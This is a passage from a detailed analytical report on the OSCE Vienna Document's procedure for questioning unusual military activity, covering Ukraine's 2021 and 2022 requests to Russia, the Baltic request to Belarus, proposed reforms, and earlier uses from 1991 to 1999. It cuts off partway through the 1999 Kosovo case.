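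The meetings also take time. Hungary's talks with Yugoslavia in 1991 lasted into a second day. The chair then has to consult and write the report "without delay", but has no fixed deadline. A government adds more time if it waits for the report before asking for the all-state meeting, as Georgia and Russia did. After the all-state meeting, the two bodies have no deadline for a recommendation.

There is a reasonable case for setting the asking state no deadline. If its right expired after, say, three days, it would have to send a formal request before it had tried a telephone call, and a bad reply would force it to call a meeting that it might prefer to keep in reserve. The drawback is that a cautious government can keep finding reasons to wait. Preparation can mostly solve this. Before it sends the F10, a government can decide which answers would satisfy it, draft the request for the next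 meeting and have its minister approve both. It can then react to a poor reply in minutes.

Even with perfect preparation, the procedure is slow compared with troop movements. A snap exercise can last up to 72 hours without observers. If a neighbour questions one in its first hour, the reply will arrive while the troops are still in the field, but by the time a two-state meeting is due, they will have been back in barracks for a day or will have moved elsewhere. In such cases, the 48-hour reply may be the only part of the procedure that arrives in time to affect what a government does.

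## Worked example: Ukraine's requests to Russia, 2021 and 2022

Ukraine took Russia through all the steps of the procedure twice, in April 2021 and February 2022. Both times, it took a week to get from the request to the meeting of all participating states. Most of the Russian troops went home after the first round, but Russia invaded after the second.

### April 2021

In the spring of 2021 Russia moved troops towards the Ukrainian border and into Crimea, the Ukrainian peninsula it had annexed in 2014. Fighting was also increasing in Donbas, where Ukraine had faced Russian-backed forces since 2014. The US Mission to the OSCE's *On Russia's military activities near Ukraine's border and in Russia-occupied Crimea* (2021) put the newly arrived troops at 15,000 to 25,000 and the total in Crimea at about 31,500. Ukraine put the Crimea total at 42,000, according to the OSCE's *81-е (специальное)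 совместное заседание Постоянного совета и Форума по сотрудничеству* (2021), the Russian-language journal of an all-state meeting that spring. Russia could have cleared up this difference of about 10,000 troops by giving the number in its reply.

Ukraine sent its request on 7 April 2021, and Russia replied two days later. Russia wrote that it was not engaged in "any significant military activity" that it had to report under the Vienna Document, according to the Ukrainian newspaper Kyiv Post. The reply followed the narrow reading of paragraph 16 and so did not address what Ukraine had asked. The Ukrainian delegation called it a formality and said it gave too little information about the size of the activity to ease anyone's concern.

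The two-state meeting took place the next day, a Saturday, with Sweden in the chair. Thirty-nine states attended, but Russia did not. Canada asked when the troops would return to their bases and why Russia had not announced the manoeuvres, according to a summary of the chair's report in Ukrinform's *OSCE condemns Russia's military activities on border with Ukraine and requires explanation*. Germany and France found the Russian reply too short and general. The United States thought the secrecy suggested that this was not a routine exercise.

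On Monday 12 April Ukraine asked for the all-state meeting. The meeting opened by video link at nine on Wednesday morning, just as the chair's 48-hour deadline expired.

This time a Russian delegate joined. An American diplomat, evidently reading a statement written beforehand, regretted Russia's absence, but later took the floor again to answer the Russian speech. Britain's ambassador, Neil Bush, had noticed the delegate and hoped for "a change of heart", according to the text of his speech in the UK government's *OSCE joint FSC-PC meeting under Vienna Document Chapter 3*.

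Russia spoke near the end and did not change its position. Its delegation described the movements as part of a winter training period that was about to finish, and pointed to the defence ministry's website for details. It said the level of detail in its reply had matched the quality of Ukraine's arguments. Much of the speech was about Ukraine, which the delegation accused of keeping up to 70,000 troops active in Donbas for seven years without giving notice or inviting observers. The delegation added that Russia had never used paragraph 16 over this, because it expected no answers to direct questions.

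The delegation also complained that Ukraine had not given every state access to Saturday's meeting. The complaint was weak, since Russia could have brought its own guests. The delegation ended by opposing any decision or recommendation.

Because of that objection, the meeting could not make joint recommendations, and those in the journal came from individual delegations. The European Union (EU) asked Russia to state the number and structure of its troops and how long they would stay, and to host a voluntary visit. France and Germany added lighter options. Russia could let defence attachés already accredited in Moscow see the exercise sites, admit foreign journalists, or hold a day for distinguished guests. Any of these would have let Russia show that it had little to hide without accepting that Ukraine had been right to ask.

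The recommendations were on the Permanent Council's agenda on 29 April (OSCE, 2021). Russia still maintained that it owed no further explanation. Then the chief of its general staff, Valery Gerasimov, gave figures himself. On 6 May, the American delegation quoted them in *On Russia's Ongoing Aggression Against Ukraine and Illegal Occupation of Crimea* (US Mission to the OSCE, 2021) as 300,000 servicemen, 35,000 pieces of weaponry and equipment, and about 900 aircraft.

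Gerasimov's total does not separate troops by place or exercise, so some may have been far from Ukraine, and Russia could still have argued that no single exercise reached the 9,000-troop threshold. But a government with 300,000 people in the field will struggle to persuade its neighbours that nothing significant is happening.

Russia did announce a withdrawal that spring. The Kyiv Post, citing American intelligence, reported that most of the troops returned to their bases but left much of their equipment and infrastructure near Ukraine. The attention in Vienna may have had some influence on the withdrawal, but nothing Russia said suggests it did, and Ukraine told the other states the following February that no significant de-escalation had followed their recommendations.

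### The request of 11 February 2022

Russian troops began gathering near Ukraine again in November 2021. By Friday 11 February 2022 there were more than 140,000 of them, and the United States was warning that they could attack at any moment. Ukraine sent its second request that day.

The foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, listed the questions on Twitter, and the news agency Interfax-Ukraine reproduced them in *Ukraine askes Russia to provide clarifications on military activities* (2022). Ukraine asked for the activity's purpose, precise location and end date, the names, number and chain of command of the formations involved, and the types of equipment. The request covered a broad area, everything next to Ukrainian territory as well as Crimea, but the questions were specific, and a staff officer could have answered nearly all of them from a table, apart from the one about purpose.

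Kuleba also said that if Russia's reply was missing, insufficient or irrelevant, Ukraine would call a meeting at which Russia would have to explain itself.

The 48 hours ran out on Sunday evening. Late that night Kuleba wrote that Russia had "failed to respond" and requested a meeting "with Russia and all participating states" within another 48 hours, as quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine requests meeting with Russia, Vienna Document participating states* (2022). Ukraine was taking the intermediate step, although Kuleba's wording suggests the all-state meeting. Poland, which chaired the OSCE that year, convened a two-state meeting with other interested states as guests.

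### The disputed reply

Russia's account differs from Kuleba's. Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, told reporters on 15 February that Russia had sent "a formal reply" the day before. News reports carried that sentence, including Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*. On its own, the sentence suggests that Russia answered Ukraine's questions a day late.

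Her full statement for the Russian Foreign Ministry clears up most of the confusion because she described two messages. In the first, Russia answered the request of 11 February by denying that it was doing anything "unusual" near Ukraine and concluding that there were no grounds for the procedure. It also accused Ukraine of massing troops on the other side of the line and shelling civilians in Donbas. She said this did not satisfy Ukraine, which then asked for a meeting. In the second message, of 14 February, Russia answered the request for a meeting and repeated its denial.

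Other governments' statements at the all-state meeting on 18 February fit her version. The OSCE's journal of the meeting, *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council and the Forum* (2022), records them. Canada referred to "Russia's response" to the request and said that it made no attempt to address Ukraine's concerns. Germany, speaking also for France, said that Russia "did not reply properly". They are unlikely to have used those words if Russia had sent nothing.

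Kuleba was therefore right only if he meant that Russia had not answered the questions, because it had sent a message. It is unclear whether the first message arrived on time. Zakharova gave no date for it, and Lithuania's complaint that Russia had refused to provide concrete answers "in a timely and proper manner" may mean that it was late. Kuleba may also have written his post before he had seen the message. His wording allowed Moscow to point out, truthfully, that it had replied.

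### The meeting of 15 February

The two-state meeting took place on Tuesday 15 February, although Ukraine's statement of 18 February dates it to the 16th. Ukraine had asked for the meeting late on the 13th, so a meeting on the 16th would have missed the 48-hour limit.

The evidence for the 15th is much stronger. The EU, Canada, Bulgaria, Latvia and Georgia all give that date, while Lithuania, Norway and Britain say "Tuesday". TASS, the Russian state agency, reported on the 15th that the consultations were taking place, in *Ukraine's request for consultations under Vienna Document groundless*. Kuleba, writing on Wednesday the 16th, mentioned "yesterday's meeting". The Ukrainian delegation probably confused this meeting with an all-state meeting about Belarus held on the 16th, which Russia also missed.

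Forty-four states came, five more than in April 2021, and again Russia was not among them. With nobody there to answer, the delegations put their questions on record, and the Polish chair included them in a report that went to all participating States. The American questions were the most detailed. The United States asked Russia:

- where exactly the operations were taking place and when they would end;
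- how many units were involved, of what types, and when each would return to its permanent location;
- why Russia thought that Chapter III did not apply to a build-up of this size;
- whether it planned an amphibious landing with the ships it had gathered in the Black Sea and, if so, where, with how many troops and why it had not announced this;
- why a government that complained about other countries' "provocative exercises" near borders was massing troops a few kilometres from Ukraine for the second time in a year.

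The last of these is closer to an accusation than a question, but most of the others are requests for places, dates and numbers. Three days later the delegations were still waiting for answers. According to TASS, the meeting ended without agreement.

### Russia's reasons for staying away

In its message of 14 February, Russia had refused to attend. Zakharova said the next day that Russia was conducting no significant activity that required notice. "We therefore see no reason for the provisions of its Chapter III to apply", she said, concluding that Russia had no need to attend. Russia had made the same argument in April 2021, when it skipped the smaller meeting but spoke at the larger one. In 2022 it refused both, and it refused the larger one two days before Ukraine requested it.

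Gavrilov, who led Russia's arms-control delegation in Vienna, was blunter, telling TASS on 17 February that the troop movements were planned combat training and that the requests from Ukraine and the Baltic states had no grounds. "We do not intend to participate in this mass psychosis", he said, blaming it on "the Anglo-Saxons". Britain reported that on 16 February the Russian delegation had told the Forum for Security Co-operation that it would never take part in the risk-reduction procedure. Gavrilov's explanation was at least consistent with what his government had said since 2021, but a refusal ever to take part is hard to reconcile with Russia's acceptance of the procedure and its use of it against Georgia in 2008.

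Zakharova gave two further reasons. First, she said Russia could have left Ukraine's request unanswered because it described Crimea, which Russia regards as its own, as "temporarily occupied". Ukraine could not easily have avoided this, since leaving out Crimea would have meant ignoring some of the most threatening forces, and treating it as Russian would have conceded the territory. Second, she said Ukraine was the real source of danger and was using the procedure to distract attention from its own army. If Russia believed this, it could have sent Ukraine a request of its own, as it had done to Georgia.

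Russia also objected in advance to any decision at the meetings. Zakharova said it had warned the other states of this in its message of 14 February, and Gavrilov repeated the objection on the 17th. Nobody had yet proposed a text. Under the consensus rule, the objection was enough to block even a mild joint recommendation, such as a briefing or a visit by attachés.

Sweden gave the most direct reply to the argument that the procedure did not apply. Its delegation said on 18 February that the Vienna Document does not give the questioned state the right to decide whether another state's concern is justified. The questioned state must give as much information as it can, and Russia's denials included no units, places or dates.

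Moscow said more in public. During the same week it announced that some units had finished their exercises and were loading equipment onto trains to go home. If these announcements had included the units' names and return dates, they would have been a good start for a reply under paragraph 16. But Canada said that open-source satellite images showed more battalions moving towards Ukraine, and Ukraine recalled that Russia had made similar announcements the previous April and left its hardware behind.

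### The all-state meeting of 18 February

Ukraine asked for the all-state meeting on Wednesday 16 February. It opened in Vienna at 10 a.m. on Friday 18 February and closed at 12.10 p.m., with Poland chairing for the Permanent Council and Azerbaijan for the Forum for Security Co-operation. Twenty-three delegations spoke, but Russia did not attend.

Ukraine began with its estimate of the forces around it. It counted between 87 and 100 battalion tactical groups, which are battalions reinforced with artillery and other weapons so that they can fight on their own. That meant between 126,500 and 150,000 troops near the border and in Crimea, with:

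- more than 1,800 tanks and 4,800 armoured combat vehicles;
- more than 1,700 artillery systems, over 600 multiple rocket launchers and 54 Iskander missile systems;
- around 430 combat aircraft and 360 helicopters;
- about 70 ships and boats in the Black Sea region, among them 11 landing ships.

The lower troop figure is fourteen times the threshold at which a state must announce an exercise, and the tank figure is seven times its threshold. The American estimate was higher, at 169,000 to 190,000 troops, up from about 100,000 on 30 January. Unlike the Ukrainian figure, it included Russia's National Guard, other internal security units and the Russian-led forces inside eastern Ukraine. Neither government had counted the troops on the ground, but even a large error would not have brought the estimates below the thresholds. Russia could have disputed both estimates by publishing its own figures.

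By then the meeting also concerned fighting in Donbas. Ukraine reported more than 40 attacks along the front line there the day before, including a shell that hit a day-care centre in Stanytsia Luhanska with 20 children inside. Three adults suffered concussion. Several delegations feared that Russia was preparing a pretext for invasion, and the Americans said it could invade "at any moment" if President Putin chose to.

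The delegations' recommendations overlapped a good deal. Ukraine wanted Russia to withdraw the additional troops, to state their size, structure, equipment, location and length of stay, and to brief the Forum regularly on activity near the border. The EU asked Russia to give the exact date the units would return, host a visit to the training areas on the Russian and Belarusian borders with Ukraine, and accept inspections. The United States proposed a helicopter flight over the area. Britain wanted Russia to reopen its territory to inspections in general. Latvia said Russia and Belarus had suspended these on the pretext of the pandemic. It also recommended measures from an older OSCE document on local crises, including details of the command structure down to the lowest possible level.

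Nearly all of this repeated what delegations had recommended in April 2021 or asked on the Tuesday. Ukraine evidently expected the same result. Its delegation said the meeting should not end with proposals that Russia would most likely ignore, and asked governments to use them as a basis for "concrete actions" in Brussels and other capitals. The request was reasonable, since the meeting had nothing more to offer. The journal contains the statements but no joint decision, and lists the next meeting as "To be announced".

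Russia invaded Ukraine on Thursday 24 February, six days after the meeting and 13 days after the request.

### The Baltic request to Belarus

Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia had started a parallel case two days before Ukraine. On 9 February Lithuania, writing for all three, asked Belarus about Union Resolve 2022, a joint exercise with Russia planned for 10 to 20 February, according to Pozirk's *Baltic States request OSCE meeting with the delegation of Belarus* (2022).

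| February 2022 | Ukraine and Russia | Baltic states and Belarus |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 9 | | Lithuania sends the request |
| Friday 11 | Ukraine sends the request | Belarus replies |
| Sunday 13 | Kuleba reports no response and asks for a meeting | |
| Monday 14 | Russia refuses to attend any meeting | Two-state meeting, Belarus present |
| Tuesday 15 | Two-state meeting, Russia absent | |
| Wednesday 16 | Ukraine asks for the all-state meeting | All-state meeting, Belarus present, Russia absent |
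| Friday 18 | All-state meeting, Russia absent | |

The date used here for Belarus's reply comes from the EU, while Belarus gives the 12th. Both could be right if Belarus sent the reply late on Friday evening Vienna time, because Minsk is two hours ahead in winter.

Belarus made the same legal argument as Russia but attended the meeting on 14 February. Its delegation began by saying that its presence should not be read as support for using the procedure. It then said that the exercise was below the thresholds for notice and that Belarus had voluntarily done more than it was required to. The Belarusian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022) lists two statements to the Forum for Security Co-operation, briefings for military attachés, press tours, accreditation for more than 150 media representatives and an invitation to Lithuania and Latvia to observe. A state can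 therefore attend and still reserve its position on whether it has to, and Russia could have done the same.

The OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council and the Forum* (2022), the journal of the 16 February meeting, records that the EU appreciated that Belarus had "honoured the Vienna Document" by engaging in a dialogue, but found that it had not answered the questions adequately. The missing information was much the same as in the Russian case: the number of troops, their main equipment, the units they belonged to and the date the Russians would leave.

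The claim about thresholds was also hard to believe. Lithuania quoted a Belarusian general, Andrei Nekrashevich, who said on 21 January that almost all of Belarus's armed forces would take part, together with Russian units. The United States estimated the Russian contingent alone at roughly 30,000 troops. Some of those units came from Russia's Eastern Military District, which lies outside the zone of application. The United States pointed out that states must also give notice when forces above the thresholds arrive from outside the zone.

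Even so, the Baltic states learned something from the exchange that Ukraine did not learn from its own. Belarus confirmed in its reply that some of the Russian units were performing tasks outside the announced exercise. It described these tasks as border defence in places that its own forces could not reinforce. Other states could then ask why Belarus needed Russian troops on its border with Ukraine, and the United States did. Ukraine estimated that 15 Russian battalion tactical groups had moved to Belarus, most of them close to that border.

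Belarus, in turn, complained that the three states had decided on the next step before reading its reply, and that it had learned of their dissatisfaction from news reports that quoted the reply. The complaint about the press was fair, because a government whose reply is quoted in the news will probably disclose less next time. But the three states had asked for numbers and dates, and Belarus could have tested their good faith by supplying them.

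It also argued that the exercise was not taking place near Lithuania or Latvia. Latvia agreed that the troops were not nearby and added that Estonia does not even border Belarus. But Latvia said the case concerned every OSCE state because it was about foreign troops next to Ukraine.

As co-organiser of the exercise, Russia was best placed to say when its troops would go home. Lithuania had expected Russia to attend both meetings. Soyuz.by's *Russia will not take part in OSCE meeting on drills in Belarus* quotes Gavrilov as saying before the second, "We will not attend the meeting." With no Russian representative present, Belarus could pass over questions about Russia's plans. The exercise was due to end on 20 February, but the Russian troops stayed in Belarus, and on 24 February they crossed the border into Ukraine and advanced on Kyiv.

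## When the questioned state denies, evades or stays away

Russia defeated the procedure in February 2022 using nearly every means available. A government that faces only one of these tactics has more options than Ukraine had, so it helps to distinguish between them.

### How each failure shows

The simplest reply for a questioned state is that paragraph 16 does not apply. This reply can arrive on time and look complete without explaining what the troops are doing. An honest state supports its denial with evidence, such as the dates on which the same brigade trained in earlier years, but a dishonest state can exploit the paragraph's undefined terms. Laggner listed those terms first among the procedure's problems at the Austrian Ministry of Defence's 2017 workshop.

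A state can also use the counting rules to deny that an activity is significant. In October 2021 the United States complained that Russia had told the Forum for Security Co-operation its Zapad 2021 exercise would involve no more than 6,400 troops under a single operational command, well below the 9,000 that require notice. Senior Russian officials were publicly giving a figure of about 200,000. According to the American statement in the OSCE journal of 20 October, when other states asked how Russia had reached the lower figure, its delegation told them to read the Vienna Document.

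A state may evade a question by answering it only in general terms. The quickest way to check for this is to mark each question that received a number, a place or a date in reply. Evasion is harder to condemn than denial, because the state has engaged with the question and may have secrets to protect. But every state sends the others this kind of detail 42 days before a large exercise, so a state can hardly claim that the strength of a brigade is too sensitive to disclose.

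Staying away is the easiest failure to see, and staying away from the all-state meeting is also a clear breach. Under the wording reproduced by CVCE (2005), a university archive, the requesting and responding states "will present their points of view" at that meeting. The drafters wrote only that the two-state meeting "will be convened", so a state that skips it can argue that it has broken no express promise.

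A state can block a decision without breaching the Vienna Document. A blocked decision shows up in the journal as many similar recommendations from individual delegations and no joint one. The objection can come from the questioned state or from an ally acting on its behalf.

Because every reply goes to all participating States, a questioned government can use its reply to spread charges against the government that asked, as Russia did in 2022. It can also attack the questioning itself. Gavrilov argued in September 2021 that the United States and NATO had "seriously discredited" the Vienna Document by accusing Russia of massing troops, and TASS has reported the charge that the West uses the document for "information war". Some countercharges are true, and a government may have good reason to raise them. But nobody has to respond to a charge made inside a reply, so a government that wants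 the facts will send a separate request, which gives the other side 48 hours to answer.

### Asking for a visit

The mildest step left to the asking state is to suggest a visit under paragraph 18. Invitations are voluntary, so the asking state has no right to a visit, and there is no deadline for one. The host sets the terms, but it should be as open as it can and, as far as practicable, take account of where the visitors want to go. Afterwards, host and visitors may send joint or individual comments to all participating States. These comments are the visitors' main protection against a staged tour, because they can report that their hosts kept them away from part of the site.

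When troops are massing at a border, a visit could show whether the units named in the state's reply are there and whether they have brought more fuel, ammunition and medical equipment than an exercise needs. Visitors would learn little about units the host left off the programme.

The asking state can also invite others to its own side of the border, as Ukraine did in 2014. If the other government has accused it of preparing an attack, foreign officers can then check the claim for themselves. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel who summarised the workshops for the Austrian compendium, cautioned that a state can show visitors its own forces on its own territory, but that such visits do not suit areas held by irregular forces, who cannot issue a state-to-state invitation and may endanger the guests.

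### Sending inspectors

An inspection is a stronger tool because the other state must accept it. The inspecting state names an area where it believes a notifiable activity is taking place and gives at least 36 hours' notice before its team enters the country. The team of four inspectors and some auxiliary staff may stay for up to 48 hours and survey the area from the ground and the air, except for any parts that the host declares restricted.

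According to an OSCE paper on the 1999 Vienna Document, states had come to inspect areas even without concrete information about an activity there. In one year, they had completed 85 inspections by the start of November. This practice helps when the questioned state denies unusual activity, because the team can go and look before anyone has agreed that the activity is unusual.

The timing of an inspection also lets the questioning government compare the reply with what its own officers have just seen. If it sends its inspection notice together with its request for an explanation, the team can enter after 36 hours, 12 hours before the reply is due. The team has to leave by hour 84, before the latest time for a two-state meeting.

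The main obstacle is the yearly limit of three inspections, which is the same for Russia as for Luxembourg. Péter Benei, an officer who worked in a Hungarian arms-control unit, told the Austrian workshop about a "quota rush" at the start of each year, when governments hurry to use the inspections before others do. A neighbour that becomes worried in the autumn may find none left. He also said the 48 hours shrink in practice because the officers who brief the team usually work normal hours. If they brief the team in an officers' club, it can hardly check what they say.

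A four-person inspection team could not have counted the whole force around Ukraine in 2022. Such a team can split into two, but even if each half had reached a new battalion tactical group every two hours, day and night, for 48 hours, the team would have seen only 48 groups, about half of Ukraine's estimate. Inspectors would not have needed a full count to disprove the claim that nothing notifiable was happening. Finding two brigades with 9,000 troops between them, exercising under one command, would have been enough. But they could not have established what the troops were for.

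Evaluation visits, which are meant to check the December data, can also help. A state must accept one a year for every 60 units it reports, up to 15 visits, as Shakirov notes. The team, usually three people, may spend up to 12 hours per working day with a unit at its base or temporary location. If a unit is away from its base, the team then knows which unit to ask about.

### Regional rules and public evidence

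Neighbours can agree on stricter rules between themselves under Chapter X of the Vienna Document. Benei mentioned extra inspections, larger teams and lower thresholds, and the OSCE paper lists 11 additional inspections under such agreements in the same year as the 85 ordinary ones. If two neighbours had agreed to announce any movement of 3,000 troops within 100 kilometres of their border, the state moving troops would have to give notice early in a build-up, and could not excuse its silence by saying that fewer than 9,000 troops were involved.

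Such an agreement needs the consent of both sides, so it has to be in place before the crisis. A state that is already massing troops is unlikely to accept one, though its refusal may persuade others that the asking state has reason to worry. Differences in size between countries also cause problems when there is no crisis. Workshop participants pointed out that a border zone covering only part of a large country may cover all of a small one.

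Whatever the questioned state does, the asking state can present its evidence to all participating States in the Permanent Council, the Forum or the yearly implementation meeting. The effect depends on whether other governments can check the evidence. Richter wrote that national intelligence always contains one state's own view of the threat, while inspections and exchanged data give all states a common set of facts. Inspection reports go to all states over the network, which makes them harder to dismiss than a ministry's estimate.

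The first workshop also advised governments to draw on the results of the CFE Treaty and of the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed observation flights. Both sources now provide much less information, because the United States left Open Skies in 2020 and Russia has left both treaties. Satellite images replace part of what was lost, but they seldom show which unit a tank belongs to and never show when it will be withdrawn.

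### Why refusal carries no penalty

Paragraph 16 contains no provision for a state that ignores it. Laggner asked the workshop what could be done about a state that "does not want to play by the book", and the participants had no real answer. They regretted that no mechanism ensured that all the states concerned attended, but nobody proposed more binding rules.

A penalty would require someone to establish a breach. That is easy when no reply arrives within 48 hours but difficult when the reply is poor, because the text sets no minimum content. The body making the finding would also have to be able to act without the accused state's consent, which neither the Permanent Council nor the Forum can do under the present rules. Finally, governments would have to agree in advance on a consequence that would apply to their own armies too, such as an extra inspection or the loss of access to other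 states' data.

Governments can still punish a refusal outside the Vienna Document, through sanctions or by withholding their own information. Withholding information is easy, but it can lead the other state to do the same, leaving both sides knowing less. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) reports that Gavrilov cited "the principle of reciprocity" to justify Russia's refusal to send its yearly data in 2023. Russia accused the Netherlands of dropping it from the list of states that receive Dutch data, and Bulgaria, Poland and France of not inviting it to their military bases.

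### Repairs that governments have proposed

By March 2017 delegations had made about 100 proposals to change the 2011 text. The table matches the main ideas to the failures they address.

| Failure | Proposed repair | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Denial that the activity qualifies | Lower thresholds; a definition of "unusual" | Disputes about which troops to count together |
| Reply without facts | Inspections beyond the yearly limit; a central database of weapons | Restricted areas, and a host that refuses entry |
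| Empty chair | No rule on attendance; a fact-finding mission could gather some of the missing facts | The mission needs the host's consent |
| Blocked decision | A mission that can start without full consensus | Any recommendation to the states concerned |
| Counter-accusations | A mission under a neutral head that examines both sides' charges | Access to the side that refuses |

Before a special meeting of the Forum in November 2016, France proposed lower thresholds for notice, and all EU member states co-sponsored the proposal. With a threshold of 5,000 troops, Russia would have had to announce Zapad 2021 even at the 6,400 troops it admitted to. But a lower threshold helps little while only troops under a single command count towards it. The workshop participants therefore also looked at the exemptions, and suggested limiting the one for snap exercises shorter than 72 hours to units that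 stay in their barracks.

Several governments wanted to strengthen Chapter III itself. In 2017 the Forum had proposals from the United States and Germany on paragraph 16, and Greece suggested an informal group of experts called "Friends of VD Chapter III". For paragraph 17, which covers hazardous incidents, Poland proposed short deadlines, research by the Conflict Prevention Centre and, if needed, a mission to gather information. Its proposal had 22 sponsors by May 2017. Nobody had proposed a change to paragraph 18.

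More inspections were a popular idea, and the United States and Russia each suggested an additional one at some point. Benei expected most states to support inspections triggered by an event, but thought they would struggle to define the event and agree who should pay. Germany's proposed central OSCE database of weapons is less ambitious. If a government identified a rare type of rocket launcher on a train, the database would help it find out which army owns the launcher, but not where it was going, because it would record types and numbers.

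Independent fact-finding has a longer history. The Netherlands and several co-sponsors proposed an OSCE inspection in 2011, and Russia included a special OSCE inspection in a proposal on paragraph 16 that it later withdrew. Germany suggested independent missions. The workshop participants imagined a neutral head and a list of experts from which the Conflict Prevention Centre could choose at short notice. They considered several ways of authorising a mission but found it unacceptable to impose one on a host, so a mission could not have entered Russia in 2022 without Moscow's consent. Even a mission limited to the Ukrainian side would have been useful, because it could have examined Russia's claim that Ukraine was preparing an attack.

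In October 2019 governments combined many of these ideas in a single package, which included better crisis measures, more frequent and thorough inspections, and rules for snap exercises. Germany drew it up with NATO countries and with Finland and Sweden, which were then outside the alliance, according to the German Federal Foreign Office. The delegate who announced the package in the Forum said at least 32 participating States supported it, according to the OSCE, and by 2021 the number was 34.

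The American delegation argued in October 2021 that the package would have made a difference that spring, because states could have used an inspection above the yearly limit to answer Ukraine's concerns. This is plausible for April 2021, when Russia was still talking to the other delegations, but much less so for February 2022. By then, according to Latvia, Russia was already keeping out ordinary inspectors, and it could have refused additional ones too. Even so, other governments can recognise a refusal to admit inspectors more easily than a reply that gives little information.

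### Russia's demand for a wider settlement first

Thirty-four states are well short of the 57 an amendment needs, and according to France, Russia refused even to discuss the package. Russia had earlier initiated two of the four amendments that states adopted in 2012 and 2013, and Shakirov writes that in the 2000s it was Western governments that gave such changes little priority.

By 2016 the Russian position had hardened. Interfax's *Russian Defense Ministry does not find it reasonable to bolster obligations* (2016) reports that Anatoly Antonov, then a deputy defence minister, saw "no point" in updating the Vienna Document while NATO was holding what he called anti-Russian exercises and dismantling military contacts. The Security and Human Rights Monitor quotes Anton Mazur, who led Russia's arms-control delegation in Vienna, as saying in June 2018 that "it is impossible to modernise the 2011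 Vienna document" without talks on conventional forces. He said NATO countries were unwilling to hold such talks. In September 2021 his successor, Gavrilov, said Russia would work on a new arms-control regime if military confrontation decreased and American and NATO forces in Europe returned to their pre-2013 levels.

Russia applied the same reasoning to a much smaller step. In November 2016 and again on 20 October 2021, the Forum considered reissuing the Vienna Document with only the amendments that all states had already accepted. Britain called this "housekeeping", and Canada pointed out that inspectors and their hosts need to work from the same version. Russia blocked it both times. In 2021 its delegation argued that states had promised to reissue the text only "as appropriate", that earlier editions had come with substantial changes, and that a new edition would give the false impression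 that all was well.

Russia's demand for a wider settlement has some merit. Shakirov notes that states developed these measures fastest in the late 1980s and 1990s, when they were also negotiating limits on weapons. He says Russia might want a new text to include information about troops that rotate through other countries, measures covering navies, and inspections of American missile-defence bases in Europe. A government that expects to disclose more about its land forces while its rivals' fleets stay exempt has reason to hold out for a broader agreement. Gavrilov also doubted that larger inspection teams would improve security much, and the experience of 2022 does little to refute him.

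Western governments argue that openness matters most when trust is low, and that a state can agree to it without giving up any weapons. Hostile alliances agreed on the first measures in 1975, which supports their argument. Gavrilov's condition was also one-sided. Much of NATO's reinforcement in eastern Europe followed Russia's annexation of Crimea, so he was asking the alliance to reverse its response while Russia kept the peninsula.

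As a compromise, Shakirov suggests that Russia accept small technical changes as separate decisions and leave the larger revision for a wider negotiation. He warned in 2019 that Russia would lose if the Vienna Document decayed, because it also gives Moscow a view of NATO's activities.

A state that disputes new commitments must still keep its existing ones, and Russia accepted this in principle. At the October 2021 meeting, its delegation said the Forum should concentrate on implementing the 2011 text and its amendments. Four months later, Russia refused to apply Chapter III to its troops around Ukraine.

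## Judging whether the procedure works: the record from 1991 to 2026

Governments had been using the procedure for three decades before its best-known failure, Russia's refusal in February 2022. About 30 requests appear in public sources, 18 of them from 2014. The table groups them by crisis.

| Date | Asking state | Questioned state | Reply | Meetings | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | Austria, Italy | Yugoslavia | On time, but Austria found it unsatisfactory | All-state | Call for a ceasefire; war in Croatia |
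| August 1991 | Hungary | Yugoslavia | Led to talks | Two-state | Yugoslav aircraft bombed a Hungarian town in October |
| April 1992 | Yugoslavia | Hungary | Rejected the claims | None known | Nothing further |
| April 1999 | Belarus | Seven states linked to NATO's air campaign | Three late, one missing | None under paragraph 16 | The campaign continued |
| Spring 1999 | Russia | Albania | Denied a duty to report | None known | Russian inspection, partly obstructed |
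| May–June 2008 | Georgia, Russia | Each other | Neither side was satisfied | Two-state and all-state | War in August |
| 2014 | Several states | Russia, Ukraine | Left the main concerns open | Three all-state | War in Donbas |
| April 2021 | Ukraine | Russia | Denial | Both; Russia attended only the second | Partial withdrawal |
| February 2022 | Baltic states | Belarus | Partial | Both; Belarus attended | Russian troops invaded Ukraine from Belarus |
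| February 2022 | Ukraine | Russia | Denial | Both; Russia absent | Invasion |

The Albanian row is the least certain. Dunay mentions Russia's request only in a footnote and leaves it out of his own count.

### Yugoslavia, 1991 and 1992

The first test came seven months after governments adopted the procedure. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence on 25 June 1991, and the Yugoslav government ordered its army to take control of the international borders in both republics. Two days later, Austria and Italy used the procedure to request an explanation. According to Lachowski's *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe* (2004), Yugoslavia met the 48-hour deadline, but its reply did not satisfy Austria. This is not surprising, since Austria could see the fighting, and knowing the army's orders would not have eased its alarm.

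The all-state meeting on 1 July called for an immediate ceasefire and for all troops to return to their barracks. No later meeting under paragraph 16 seems to have produced anything as strong. A ceasefire followed in Slovenia, but other efforts were under way at the same time, including a meeting of senior officials in Prague on 3 and 4 July under the separate emergency procedure and a European Community monitoring mission. By late summer the CSCE had left most of the crisis to the Community, partly because Belgrade could block any resolution.

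CSCE ministers responded in January 1992 by agreeing that states could take political action without the consent of the state concerned in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of CSCE commitments. The exception did not help Ukraine in 2021 or 2022, when Russia's objection still blocked a joint recommendation.

Hungary's complaint covered Yugoslav troop movements along the border and flights into Hungarian airspace. Hungary's partners praised it for choosing the smaller meeting. On 27 October, about two months after the talks, Yugoslav aircraft bombed the Hungarian town of Barcs. Hungary protested three days later, this time citing the procedure for hazardous incidents.

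In April 1992 Yugoslavia questioned Hungary about alleged activities by Croatian and Hungarian forces, and Hungary rejected the claims. If there were no such activities, a flat denial was honest. But it reads much like the denials Russia sent 30 years later, so other governments need evidence from outside the exchange to judge a reply.

### Kosovo, 1999

Nobody used the procedure between the mid-1990s and the spring of 1999, when Belarus questioned seven states about NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo. Dunay dates the request to 1 April and Simonet to 6 April. Simonet says the last reply arrived on 9 April, which would be six days late if the request was made on 1 April and one day late if it was made on 6 April.

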